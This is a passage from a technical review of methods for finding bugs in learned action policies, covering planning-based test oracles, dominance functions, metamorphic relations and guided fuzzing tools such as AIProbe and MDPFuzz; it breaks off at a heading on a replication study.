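Action elimination removes one action, along with any later actions that have become impossible, and checks whether the rest still reaches the goal. In the five-move Blocksworld plan, removing the first move fails because C stays on top of A. Removing the second move, which puts A on B, makes the later move that takes A off B impossible, so that move drops out too, and the remaining three moves still reach the goal. Finding the best set of actions to remove is computationally hard in general, so Aras tries actions one after another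 and may miss some that could be removed.

Deleting actions from a plan can't add the new actions that a better plan may need. To find such plans, Aras explores a limited number of states around each state on the plan and joins them into a graph. It then computes the lowest-cost path through the graph from the start to the goal. If time remains, it doubles the limit and repeats the search from the improved plan. Nakhost and Müller found that this works best when a task consists of several loosely connected parts, as in Transport, where a better route for one truck doesn't change the others' routes.

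Aras needs a valid plan to start from, so it can't help when the policy fails to reach the goal. The *lookahead oracle* works whether or not the policy succeeds. It tries every sequence of up to two actions, then runs the policy from the resulting state. If the policy then reaches the goal at a lower total cost, or reaches it where it had failed before, the original state is a bug. In the Blocksworld example, the oracle would move C to the table and B onto C, after which the policy would need only one more move. For this to work, the policy only has to perform well from some state near the one where it goes wrong.

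An even simpler check works in domains where the agent can undo every action. There, as in VisitAll, every failure to reach the goal is a bug. A similar check uses the random walk that produced the test state to find plans that cost more than necessary. Suppose the walk reached the test state from an earlier state in three moves, each with a cost of 1, and the policy can reach the goal from that earlier state at a cost of 10. If each move back also costs 1, the agent can return to the earlier state and reach the goal at a total cost of 13, so a policy whose plan from the test state costs 16 has made a mistake.

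### What the oracles found

Steinmetz and colleagues tested these oracles on action schema networks (ASNets). Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (*ASNets*, 2019) designed the architecture so that one set of learned weights fits every task in a domain, however many blocks or trucks the task contains. A network learns by copying an ordinary planner's choices on a handful of small problems, and can then act quickly in much larger ones. Such a policy is worth testing because success on the small problems doesn't guarantee success on the large ones.

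The experiment used ten planning domains and included only tasks that the policy solved from their usual start state. A generator produced up to 200 test states per task, using random walks steered towards states where the policy does badly. The table gives the recall of the three cost oracles among test states that the policy solved, for the seven domains where actions can be undone.

| Domain | Lookahead | Aras | Going back | Any of the three |
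|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 49.0% | 20.1% | 5.0% | 56.5% |
| Satellite | 70.5% | 37.4% | 1.0% | 74.9% |
| Scanalyzer | 12.3% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 16.3% |
| Transport | 37.1% | 48.6% | 1.5% | 48.8% |
| Gripper | 15.2% | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.2% |
| Storage | 13.9% | 23.4% | 0.4% | 23.4% |
| VisitAll | 12.2% | 15.4% | 2.9% | 23.1% |

Every reported state is a real bug, so the Blocksworld policy wasted moves in more than half of the test states it solved. Nobody knows how many of the remaining states are also bugs, because computing optimal plans for most of these tasks is infeasible. The percentages also don't describe the policy's everyday performance, because of how the generator chose the states. Some samples are small too, as in Satellite, where the policy solved only about nine test states per task.

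Aras did well in Transport, as its developers' findings would suggest. It did worse than lookahead in Blocksworld, possibly because moving one block often affects several others. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to Satellite, where different satellites can work independently. Retracing the walk almost never helped, because the policy seldom does badly enough to make that an improvement.

Two other domains, Matching Blocksworld and Floortile, show why a witness matters when a policy fails to solve a state. Both contain dead ends, states from which no plan reaches the goal. The researchers wrote a special program for each domain to determine exactly which states were solvable. Only 1.1% of the policy's failures in Matching Blocksworld and 4.6% of those in Floortile were avoidable.

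Looking ahead takes a lot of computing time, because the policy has to be run from each state reached, and runs often had hundreds of steps. If ten actions are available in every state, looking two actions ahead leads to about 100 states. At a fifth of a second per decision, running the policy for 100 steps from each would take more than half an hour for a single test state. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore limited the lookahead to two actions, and allowed five hours per task to generate the test states and another ten hours to check them.

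### Separating agent errors from impossible tasks

All these oracles rely on a written planning model. Mehta and colleagues apply the same idea when only a simulator is available. Their tool, AIProbe, sorts failures into *agent errors*, where the agent failed although a safe plan existed, and *environment errors*, where no safe plan existed.

The tester first lists everything that can vary in the environment, such as the size of a grid or the position of an obstacle, with the range of values for each. AIProbe spreads its samples over these ranges by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal intervals and draws from every one. It then looks for a plan by trying random sequences of actions in the simulator. It sets the length of the sequences from a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. In one example, the start and goal are 40 squares apart, but the tool begins with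 sequences of 124 actions. The search continues from where each sequence ends and backs up when it reaches an unsafe state. The rough estimate doesn't make AIProbe's reports of agent errors less reliable, because a plan counts only if it worked in the simulator.

Mehta and colleagues tested one publicly available agent per domain, along with versions they had deliberately damaged. Some damaged versions lacked part of the state information, some had learned from an incomplete reward function, and some had both defects. The table shows averages over ten sets of 10,000 tasks. ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In cooperative navigation, three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding.

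| Domain | Planner found a plan | Judged impossible | Errors, original agent | Errors, missing information | Errors, incomplete reward | Errors, both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

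The clearest result comes from cooperative navigation, where the original agents failed in roughly 150 tasks, about a third of which were impossible. Hiding the other agents' positions raised the number of real errors from 98 to 4,688, so the tool easily detected the damage.

In ACAS Xu, the damaged agents made fewer errors than the original. Mehta and colleagues explain that the defects made the aircraft fly faster and cover more distance, which happened to avoid collisions. A known defect in training therefore doesn't always show up as bugs. The ACAS Xu figures may be unreliable, though, because the study reports an average of 54 failures for the original agent in one comparison and 483 in another.

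The study also compares AIProbe with *MDPFuzz* and with CureFuzz, a similar tool that favours unfamiliar situations. In cooperative navigation, AIProbe found 139 distinct failures, CureFuzz 85 and *MDPFuzz* 52. In Lava, AIProbe found about 6,800 failures and CureFuzz about 214,000, but CureFuzz could run for 12 hours and try many more tasks. None of AIProbe's 6,800 failures was a bug, and its advantage over the other two tools is that it can show this.

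AIProbe is less reliable when it classifies a task as impossible, because a search that samples action sequences may miss one that works. When Mehta and colleagues gave two search methods 30 minutes for each Flappy Bird task, AIProbe's search classified 817 tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search could show this for only 20 and ran out of time on most of the others. Some of the 817 may well have a solution. In the main experiment, about 77% of Flappy Bird tasks also remained undecided.

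The method did not work on BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot. The original agent failed in 7,880 of 10,000 tasks, but Mehta and colleagues could not tell how many of those failures were due to the agent's decisions. Their planner needs the same actions to produce the same results every time, and they report that rounding errors in the physics engine can make the results differ.

### If a planner can solve the task, why train a policy?

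One objection to planner-based testing is that it works only in states where a planner can find a good plan, and in those states one could use the planner instead of the policy. The objection is stronger for ASNets, which learn by copying a planner.

One reply is that testing happens offline, so a tester can spend half an hour on a state, while a collision-avoidance system has to react at once. This is convincing for aircraft and cars but weaker for the planning benchmarks, where a slow network may need a minute or more to complete a run, and a planner can solve many tasks in that time. The reply also doesn't help with tasks that no planner can solve even in hours. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues faced this limit in *On Picking Good Policies*. They could train ASNets only on tasks that the teacher planner solved within seconds. Some of their test tasks were too large for that planner to solve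 in a reasonable time, so they used an oracle that can confirm bugs without planning.

Another reply is that the planner only has to beat the policy sometimes. A planner that fails in nine states out of ten would be useless as a controller, but its plans for the tenth could still expose bugs. Sievers and colleagues used hill climbing to look for plans in states where an ASNet policy had failed. It found one in 98.6% of these states in Rovers, 60.1% in Sokoban, 2.7% in Childsnack, and none of the 2,569 in Floortile. A combination of other oracles confirmed at least 9.6% of the same Floortile failures as bugs. A planner's bug reports therefore come mostly from tasks that suit planners, which may be the tasks where a learned policy matters least. For Rovers problems of this size, for example, the planner is probably worth considering as a replacement for the policy.

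The best answer to the objection is that testing a policy can be easier than doing the policy's job. In Blocksworld, finding some plan is easy because the robot can always put everything on the table first, but finding the shortest plan is computationally hard. A planner that uses the table method can expose every failure to reach the goal, yet it would be a poor replacement for a policy trained to save moves. Similarly, a planner that finds a collision-free path for a car may ignore travel time. But such a test finds only violations of the simpler objective. Even a simple objective can be hard to check. In Matching Blocksworld and Floortile, deciding exactly whether a state was solvable took a program written for each domain.

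The witness can also come from another policy instead of a planner. Training an ASNet produces many intermediate versions of the policy, which developers normally throw away. Sievers and colleagues kept 240 policies from training, chose one to test and selected 20 others as rivals. For each test state, they ran up to five rivals from that state, and sometimes more from later states on the tested policy's run. Even if a rival never reaches the goal, it may reach a later state on that run at a lower cost. The tester can then join the rival's path to the rest of the run to form a better plan.

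Among states that the tested policy solved, this method confirmed 68.5% as bugs in Blocksworld and 47.1% in Transport, compared with 32.2% and 30.1% for Aras. It doesn't need a planner that can handle the test task, so it works on any task the policies can run on. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes and can easily get one stuck, it confirmed only 6.1% of the failures as bugs, compared with 60.1% for hill climbing, probably because policies from the same training process tend to share weaknesses.

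## Can the relations between states be computed instead of written by hand?

An oracle that compares two runs requires a relation specifying which of the two states is easier. So far, people have written these relations by hand for each new environment. If a task comes with a written planning model, a program can derive the relations and prove that they hold. Eisenhut and colleagues built test oracles this way. Their relations also specify how much easier one state is than another, which exposes errors that can't be detected from the order alone.

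### From imitation to dominance

The idea builds on *simulation*, an older concept for comparing systems that move from state to state. A state $t$ simulates a state $s$ if $t$ satisfies the goal whenever $s$ does, and every action available in $s$ is also available in $t$ and leads to a state that simulates the one reached from $s$. For example, a delivery truck with two units of fuel simulates the same truck with one unit, because it can make every trip the other can and always has more fuel left afterwards. If $t$ simulates $s$, every plan for $s$ is also a plan for $t$, so $t$ relaxes $s$.

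Simulation is stricter than a tester needs. If a truck has to bring a package from A to B, a state with the package already at B is easier than one with the package still at A. But the easier state doesn't simulate the harder one, because the package can't be loaded at A when it's already at B. For testing, only the cost of reaching the goal matters, whichever actions are used.

Write $h^*(s)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan from $s$, or infinity if there is none. A *dominance function* $D$ assigns a number to each pair of states such that, whenever $s$ is solvable,

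$$D(s,t) \;\le\; h^*(s) - h^*(t).$$

If $D(s,t) = 2$, the best plan from $t$ costs at least 2 less than the best plan from $s$. A value of 0 means $t$ is at least as easy as $s$, which is all that a hand-written relaxation can express. A value of −1 means $t$ may be harder, but by at most 1, and $-\infty$ means the program found no relation. $D$ bounds the difference between the two costs even when neither cost is known.

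### How a program finds the numbers

Torralba (2017) developed these functions in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning* to make planners faster, since a planner can discard a state if it has already found a better one. Computing the exact difference for every pair of states would require solving the task from every state, so the method splits the task into small parts, compares states within each part and adds up the results.

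In a slightly enlarged version of Torralba's example, a truck drives between three places, A, B and C, and has to bring packages to B. A direct road connects each pair of places. Driving, loading and unloading each cost 1. The truck's position is one part of the task, and each package is another.

A package in the truck is better by 1 than a package at A, because it no longer needs loading. A package at B is better by another 1, because it no longer needs unloading, so B is better than A by 2.

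The truck's position isn't part of the goal, so the program starts by treating all positions as equal, with a value of 0 for each pair. It then checks whether a truck at B can match every action a truck at A can take. The truck at A can load a package there, but the truck at B has to drive to A first, which takes one extra step, so the program lowers the value for B compared with A from 0 to −1. It keeps lowering values until every action has a match consistent with them.

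The program also has to check that a matching action does no harm in the other parts. Driving leaves a package at A where it is, and a package in the truck stays in the truck. If driving used up fuel, the program could not treat the detour as costing only 1.

Torralba proved that the sum over all parts is a valid dominance function for the whole task, but it is often loose. For example, one state may have the truck at B and the package at A, while another has the truck at A with the package on board. The truck's position contributes −1 and the package contributes 1, so $D = 0$. The best plans from these states take 4 and 2 steps, so the true difference is 2. A loose value can make a tester miss a bug, but it can't cause a false alarm. The program computes the function once for each task, and comparing two states then takes only a few additions.

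### A stricter test for bugs

Let $c(s)$ be the cost of the policy's own plan from $s$, or infinity if the policy never reaches the goal. No plan costs less than the best one, so $h^*(s) \le c(s)$. Together with the definition of $D$, this gives

$$h^*(t) \;\le\; h^*(s) - D(s,t) \;\le\; c(s) - D(s,t).$$

If the policy's cost on $t$ is higher than the number on the right, then $t$ is a bug. Rearranged, this is the test that Eisenhut and colleagues use:

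$$c(s) - c(t) \;<\; D(s,t).$$

Suppose that in $s$ the truck and two packages are at A. The policy loads both packages, drives to B and unloads them, at a cost of 5. In $t$, one of the packages is already at B, so $D(s,t) = 2$ and some plan solves $t$ at a cost of 3. But on $t$ the policy drives from A to B through C, at a cost of 4. Its cost is only 1 lower than on $s$, not the required 2, so $t$ is a bug. A plain relaxation would have missed this bug because the policy still did better on the easier state.

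Negative values help find bugs in harder states. Let $t'$ be the state with both packages at A and the truck at B. It is harder than $s$, so a higher cost alone does not indicate a mistake. But $D(s,t') = -1$ means that some plan solves $t'$ at a cost of at most 6. If the policy first drives to A by way of C and its total cost is 7, then $t'$ is a bug.

The test is simplest when the policy fails on $t$. The policy's cost on $t is then infinite, so any success from $s$ proves a bug as long as $D(s,t)$ is not $-\infty$.

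### Altering states and passing on bounds

Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle from this test. The *state-morphing oracle* follows the design of π-fuzz. It takes a test state and changes one variable, such as a package's position. It changes only one at a time because $D$ is a sum, and a single term of $-\infty$ makes the whole sum useless. The oracle keeps the altered state if the dominance function relates it to the original, and runs the policy on up to ten of these states, chosen at random. The altered states don't have to be reachable in normal operation.

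Running the policy takes most of the time, so the oracle stops each run as soon as it can no longer prove anything. For example, if the policy's cost on the test state is 4 and $D$ is 2, the oracle stops a run from the altered state once its cost reaches 6.

The *bound-maintenance oracle* avoids most of these extra runs. For every state it has seen, it stores an upper bound $u(s)$, a cost that is certainly enough to reach the goal from there. At first this is the cost of the policy's own plan. When a new test state arrives, the oracle compares it with all the earlier ones, in both directions, and lowers the bounds where it can:

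$$u(t) \;\leftarrow\; \min\big(u(t),\; u(s) - D(s,t)\big).$$

Whenever $u(t)$ falls below $c(t)$, the state $t$ is a bug. A state that passed earlier can therefore turn out to be a bug when another state is tested later. The oracle also applies this comparison to the states along each run, from last to first, because a bug late in a run makes every earlier state in that run a bug too. The error is at least $c(t) - u(t)$, though Eisenhut and colleagues did not use this difference to rank bugs.

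So far all the bounds come from policy runs, so a consistent mistake can still go undetected. Suppose the truck policy always drives from A to B by way of C, and therefore needs 6 for $s$ and 4 for $t$. The difference is exactly 2, so the comparison finds no bug. If a planner then finds a plan for $s$ that needs only 5, this proves that $s$ is a bug. It also lowers the bound on $t$ to $5 - 2 = 3$, which proves that $t$ is a bug even though the planner was never run on $t$.

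This is consistent with the theorem of Steinmetz and colleagues that comparing the bounds of two states adds nothing, because the theorem applies when the tester calculates each state's bounds separately and then subtracts one from the other. A dominance function bounds the difference directly, using the structure of the task. Before the planner ran, nobody had an upper bound below 4 for $t$, and the comparison produced one. The verdict still depends on an upper bound below the policy's cost, as the theorem requires. The oracle reports only this bound, so a developer who wants to see the better plan for $t$ still has to find it.

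Eisenhut and colleagues' combined oracle first tries its stored bounds, with the help of a search through at most 100 states. If that doesn't confirm a bug, it calls Aras, a program that shortens existing plans, or a hill-climbing planner if the policy produced no plan. It then passes any lower cost it finds on to the other states.

### Results on nine planning domains

The researchers tested ASNet policies in nine domains and gave each oracle four hours per task, including the time to compute the dominance function. They compared the oracles only on test states that all of them had processed. The table shows recall for six of the domains, measured over all these states, whether or not the policy solved them.

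| Domain | Lookahead | Aras or hill climbing | Altered states | Stored bounds, no search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 4.1% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Gripper | 45.6% | 84.1% | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.6% | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Satellite | 48.9% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 52.7% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 28.9% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 29.5% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.4% |

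In Satellite, the stored bounds needed no planning during the test and came within two percentage points of Aras and hill climbing, and the combination beat both. In VisitAll, the combined oracle reached 82.0%, close to the 85.0% that all the oracles found together. In Gripper, Storage and Transport, the combination added almost nothing to what the planning tools found alone.

Blocksworld is the clear exception, with lookahead reaching 59.7% and the combined oracle only 34.7%. The stored bounds contributed nothing without search, probably because moving one block changes what the arm can do with the others, so the task doesn't split well into parts. Lookahead also has the advantage of running the policy again from nearby states, which the combined oracle doesn't do.

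Altering states did poorly almost everywhere, partly because of the choice of policy. ASNets are so slow that the oracle could make only ten comparisons per test state. A faster policy would allow many more, and Eisenhut and colleagues expect the oracle's recall would then rise, though they call this an informed guess.

The more practical gain may be speed, since the bound-maintenance oracle usually found its first bugs much earlier than the planners. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, a search-based oracle eventually overtook it, but only after more than half an hour. Finding bugs early suits a developer who wants some to work on now. The stored bounds also help the short search. In Gripper, a search limited to 1,000 steps confirmed 64.0% of states on its own and 84.0% with them.

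Sievers and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on ten domains from a newer planning competition. In Miconic, where lifts carry passengers between floors, relations between states alone confirmed 46.8% of the solved test states as bugs, compared with 15.2% for Aras. In Blocksworld they confirmed 0.3%. Every failure in Transport is a bug, so it is less impressive that they confirmed 91.5% of the failures there. In Sokoban they confirmed only 10.5% of the failures, far fewer than hill climbing did.

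Adding the comparison with other policies gave the best results. In Blocksworld, the combined oracle alone confirmed 48.1% of the failures as bugs, the comparison alone confirmed 35.4%, and the two together confirmed 75.0%, so the two methods evidently find largely different bugs.

### What the method requires

A dominance function needs a written planning model, which a simulator such as LunarLander doesn't provide. The model must also be deterministic. Eisenhut and colleagues leave tasks with random effects to future work, because the dominance functions would have to change.

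Even with a suitable model, computing the dominance function can take too much memory. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut and colleagues started with 90 test tasks per domain and excluded those where the preparations, which included computing the dominance functions, exceeded the memory limit. This left 39 tasks in Rovers and 43 in Sokoban. The reported recall therefore covers only tasks the method could handle. The excluded tasks are probably the larger ones, where people are most likely to want a learned policy.

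*Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much dominance functions can establish on their own. It asks whether a given action starts an optimal plan, which the functions can sometimes settle without search. If the truck takes an action that costs 1, and the function shows that the resulting state is less than 1 closer to the goal, the action was not optimal. Of 3,178 such questions from planning competitions, dominance functions settled 314, while a specialised search settled 1,640. The functions settled 70 questions that the search didn't, all from just three domains.

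This is harder than confirming bugs because the answer has to be exact, whereas a bug test can use any margin that is large enough. But it suggests that the functions provide little information in many domains. The researchers recommend them as a quick first check before a search when there are many questions about the same task.

### Proved relations and learned ones

Most software has no planning model, so other researchers have tried to learn metamorphic relations from runs of the program. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) does this for short Java methods. The tool changes an input in a standard way, such as adding 1 to a number or reversing a list, then runs both the original program and copies with deliberate faults. An evolutionary search combines and alters candidate formulas and keeps those that hold for the original program but fail for the faulty copies.

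A relation learned this way can be false. One of the test programs computes $k^e$. With $k = -128$, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 changes the result from 16,384 to −128. From this run, the tool might correctly infer that lowering the exponent by 1 divides the result by $k$. But the run also fits the rule that lowering the exponent always changes the result, which is false when $k = 1$ because every power of 1 is 1.

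GenMorph therefore tests its relations, first with random inputs and then with a directed search for counterexamples, and discards those it refutes. In 13 of the 23 methods tested, this filter discarded more than half of the relations. For three methods, the directed search refuted over 40% of the relations that had survived the random inputs. In 18 methods, the remaining relations caught more than a fifth of the planted faults on average. A relation that survives the filter may still be false, because the search for counterexamples has a time limit.

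Another problem for testing policies is that GenMorph learns relations from how a program behaves, which may not be how it should behave. Ayerdi and colleagues say a person may need to check the relations for this reason. If a truck policy always drives through C, the detour will satisfy relations learned from its runs. Like thresholds learned from a trained policy, these relations could expose faults only in later versions. A dominance function comes from the model of the task, so the policy's behavior can't influence it.

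Language models can now write relations too, with a similar risk. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the relations these models write can sound plausible but be logically invalid. Even without this risk, false alarms are common when nobody can prove the relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 reported violations, which found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input.

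The clearest evidence for the value of proof comes from a neighbouring field. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test mathematical models that a language model has written from problems described in words, such as how to buy supplies at the lowest cost. They derive their relations from optimisation theory. For example, a larger budget can never raise the lowest achievable cost. If the minimum cost a model gives rises from 3,540 to 3,890 when the budget is raised from 200 to 401, the model is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

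The proved tests raised no false alarms on models known to be correct, while a tester with a tuned threshold flagged 54.9% of them. The threshold tester requires the result to change by at least 5% when an input becomes extreme, but a correct model's result may not change at all if that input wasn't a limiting factor. The proved tests still caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error.

The proofs depend on their premises. Li and Hai's tests require identifying which number in the text is a budget and which is a cost, and in practice a language model extracts this information. Among flagged models that still produced the right value, only 23.2% of the flags came from real structural defects. Dominance functions have a similar limitation. If a warehouse model leaves out the slippery tiles, a relation between two states can be provably correct for the model but false in the warehouse.

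### Relations for testing planners

Planners can also have bugs, and a planner meant to guarantee optimal plans needs a test that doesn't rely on another optimal planner. *Mutation Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework called MorphinPlan for such testing. It explores states the agent can reach from the start and turns some of them into new planning tasks. To choose which ones, it uses mutation testing, in which testers plant faults and keep the test cases that reveal them.

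New tasks of this kind can expose a bad plan because the tester knows a route to each new start state. Suppose the agent can reach a state in 3 steps, and the planner finds a 5-step plan from there. Then the original task has an 8-step solution, so if the planner gave a 10-step plan for it, that plan was not optimal. The known route shows that the original start is at most 3 steps harder than the new one, so −3 is a valid value for $D$. Such relations need no computation beyond following the route, but they cover only pairs of states with a known route between them.

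People still design many relations by hand. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) uses four for agents that plan tasks in a physical scene. One compares the agent's original plan with its plan for a stricter goal. By definition, a plan that achieves the stricter goal also achieves the original one, so if it is more efficient than the original plan, the original plan was wasteful. Another relation is that changing only the look of the scene should not change the best path, which holds only if the change really is cosmetic.

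A newer way to compute relations might let testers compare more pairs of states. In *What Makes You Special?*, Tollund, Larsen and Torralba (2025) compute which of one state's plans another state can match, even if it can't match all of them. For example, suppose two otherwise identical trucks have 70 and 50 units of fuel, and each trip uses one unit. The truck with 50 units can match any of the other truck's plans that take at most 50 trips.

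Tollund and colleagues developed this to guide planners, but it would also suit policy testing, because the tester already has the policy's actual run from the first state. If that run used only 12 trips, the truck with 50 units could have made the same trips at the same cost, so any worse result from that state would be a bug.

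## How are test situations found, and does guided search beat random testing?

An oracle can only check the states it receives, and a well-trained policy may fail from just one start state in a hundred, so most random tests will find no bugs. Guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. This takes computing time that could have gone into more random tests, so guided search beats random testing only if its tests find bugs often enough to make up for running fewer of them.

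### Random walks through a planning task

Steinmetz and colleagues build their pool of test states with random walks of one to five actions. The first walk begins at the task's usual starting point, and later ones can begin at any state already in the pool.

An unguided walk chooses each available action with equal probability. The *cost bias* favours actions that lead to states from which the policy takes many steps to reach the goal. If the three available actions lead to states from which the policy needs 5, 10 and 25 steps, the walk takes them with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. If the policy fails from one of these states, the state joins the pool, but the walk doesn't continue through it because its neighbours would probably show the same failure.

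The table shows how often the resulting states were bugs. The failure columns give avoidable failures as a share of all test states. The wasteful-plan columns give the share of policy-solved states that at least one oracle confirmed as bugs.

| Domain | Failures, unguided | Failures, cost bias | Wasteful plans, unguided | Wasteful plans, cost bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5% | 64.4% | 33.8% | 56.5% |
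| Satellite | 16.9% | 85.7% | 38.3% | 74.9% |
| Transport | 17.7% | 50.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| VisitAll | 79.9% | 86.9% | 28.8% | 23.1% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.9% | 1.1% | 53.5% | 60.0% |

The bias made failures much easier to find in Blocksworld and Satellite. However, the biased search finds its first bugs later than an unguided search, because the generator must run the policy from every possible next state. In the longer sessions that Steinmetz and colleagues examined, which lasted up to 48 hours, the biased search tended to overtake the unguided one.

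They also tried a *novelty filter*, which admits a state to the pool only if it contains a pair of values that no state already in the pool contains, such as the truck at B and the package at C. The filter hardly changed the share of bugs, but it spread them across more regions, which are groups of bug states connected by single actions. In Transport, the states with avoidable failures formed 5.7 regions on average with the filter and 1.1 without it. A pool with only one region may contain the same mistake many times.

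### Scoring the shape of a run

The cost bias can't distinguish a wasteful run from one that is long because the goal is far away. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, therefore score the shape of a run. Their *detour* measure takes every pair of states on the run and compares what the policy spent between them with an estimate of the cheapest route:

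$$\text{detour}(s) = \max_{i<j}\big(c(s_i,s_j) - h(s_i,s_j)\big).$$

Here $c(s_i,s_j)$ is the policy's cost from the earlier state $s_i$ to the later state $s_j$, and $h(s_i,s_j)$ is the estimate. The other two measures replace only the estimate. One scores near-loops, since a policy can only fail by going in circles if the task has no dead ends. The other scores lack of progress towards the goal. Suppose a policy spends 12 units between two states:

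| Measure | What it subtracts from 12 | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | estimated cost of the direct route | 3 | 9 |
| Near-loop | estimated cost of going back to the earlier state | 2 | 10 |
| Lack of progress | drop in the estimated distance to the goal | 20 − 19 = 1 | 11 |

If the distances were exact, a positive detour score from a solvable state would prove a bug. But they are estimated with a quick calculation that ignores the harmful effects of actions, so a high score only indicates where to look. An oracle that combines stored bounds with a planner then has to confirm any bug.

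The detour measure worked well in Beluga, a simplified version of a logistics problem at Airbus, in which aircraft parts have to go from a transport plane to the factory in the right order. The oracle confirmed 35.9% of states from unguided walks as bugs, 41.7% with the cost bias and 51.8% with the detour measure. At least one of the new measures beat both older options in 12 of the 18 combinations of policy type and domain, but the gain over the cost bias was often small. In Elevator, the share of confirmed bugs was 75.0% with unguided walks, 89.8% with the cost bias and 92.6% with the detour measure.

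In Floortile, guidance lowered the share of confirmed bugs from 11.3% in unguided walks to 5.2%, with both the cost bias and the detour measure. This is probably because this version of the generator always moves to a state from which the policy fails, if one is available. Floortile has dead ends, and nearly all the failures there were unavoidable in the earlier experiments, so the walk moves towards states that no policy could solve. Results from a variant that used exact distances to score lack of progress, and could therefore recognise unsolvable states, support this explanation. The variant reached 31.4% on a smaller set of Floortile states, compared with 8.5% for unguided walks.

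*Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that distance from the goal is not a good enough guide by itself. In Satellite, walks steered towards distant states produced 61.9% confirmed bugs, compared with 75.0% for unguided walks. A useful measure has to take account of what the policy does as well as how hard the state is.

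The study also shows that using this information slows the search. In an hour per Blocksworld task, unguided walks filled the pool with 100 states, while walks guided by a form of the detour measure produced about 50. On equal numbers of states, the guidance raised the share of confirmed bugs from 19.7% to 31.6%. If those shares held for the full pools, the unguided hour would have yielded about 20 bugs and the guided hour about 16. Guidance could still be the better choice because the oracle also needs time. Schuler and colleagues allowed it two hours per pool, and a slow oracle is better used on a small pool with a high share of bugs.

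Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further distance measures would help much. Where they could compute exact distances, the results were usually not much better than with the estimates.

### States on the edge of danger

A video game has no written planning model for computing these estimates. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) search the simulator directly. They test agents that play Super Mario Bros., in which Mario has to run through a level without dying.

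Whenever Mario dies, the depth-first search goes back to the last state with an untried action. It stops when it finds a route to the end of the level. Some states on this route are *boundary states*, where one action is still safe but another led only to death. Because the same action can have different outcomes, the search repeats each action. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of seeing it.

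Each test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. If Mario dies, the test fails. The rest of the recorded route, found by the same search, shows that Mario could have survived from that state. Because chance affects the outcome, a route that worked once may not always work, so Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times.

The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed in about 10% of these runs. The least safe agent, which had the largest set of actions, failed in about 38%. Every agent could have followed the recorded route, because the search needed only the two actions they all shared. Starting a few steps before or after a boundary state exposed failures in places where starting at the boundary state had exposed none.

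An evolutionary search also generates a wider range of tests from the recorded route. It inserts, removes and changes actions, or joins parts of two runs, and favours runs that earn a high reward and visit new states. The tester replays the first part of a mutated run, lets the agent take over, and compares the agent's average reward with what the rest of the mutated run earns. When the agent took over early in the level, only the well-trained two-action agent did better than the mutated runs.

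Finding the route took a few minutes on a laptop and the mutations took a few hours, while training the agents had taken days on a computing cluster. But the method works only if a simple search can solve the task, which is much easier in a game where Mario mostly runs right than in city traffic. The boundary tests also stay close to a single route, so they can't show what the agent does elsewhere in the level.

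### How MDPFuzz learns from earlier runs

*MDPFuzz* needs no solution to the task. It changes only the start state and treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes. Its procedure is as follows:

1. Choose start states at random, run the policy from each, and record the total reward.
2. Change each start state slightly and run the policy again. The difference between the two rewards is the state's *sensitivity*.
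3. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, alter it and run the policy.
4. If the run ends in a crash, record the altered state. Otherwise, add the state to the pool if the policy earned less than from the original state, or if the run was unlike earlier ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time is up.

Sensitive states are promising because a small change there makes a large difference, and a falling reward suggests that the search is getting closer to a crash. To judge whether a run is new, the tool estimates its density among the runs it has already seen:

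$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

The first factor measures how common the start state is. Each of the others measures how common it is to go from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and $M$ is the number of states in the run. The estimates of $p$ come from two *Gaussian mixture models*, which describe data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. One model covers single states and the other covers pairs of successive states. If the car stayed in the middle of the lane in all earlier runs, a run in which it drifts towards the kerb has a low density. The tool then keeps that run's start state, even though nothing went wrong, and updates both models.

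In 12-hour sessions, the tool found 598 crashes across five models, including controllers for cars and aircraft. In the original evaluation, it also found more crashes than a version without the density model, which seemed to show that looking for new kinds of runs helped.

### What the replication found

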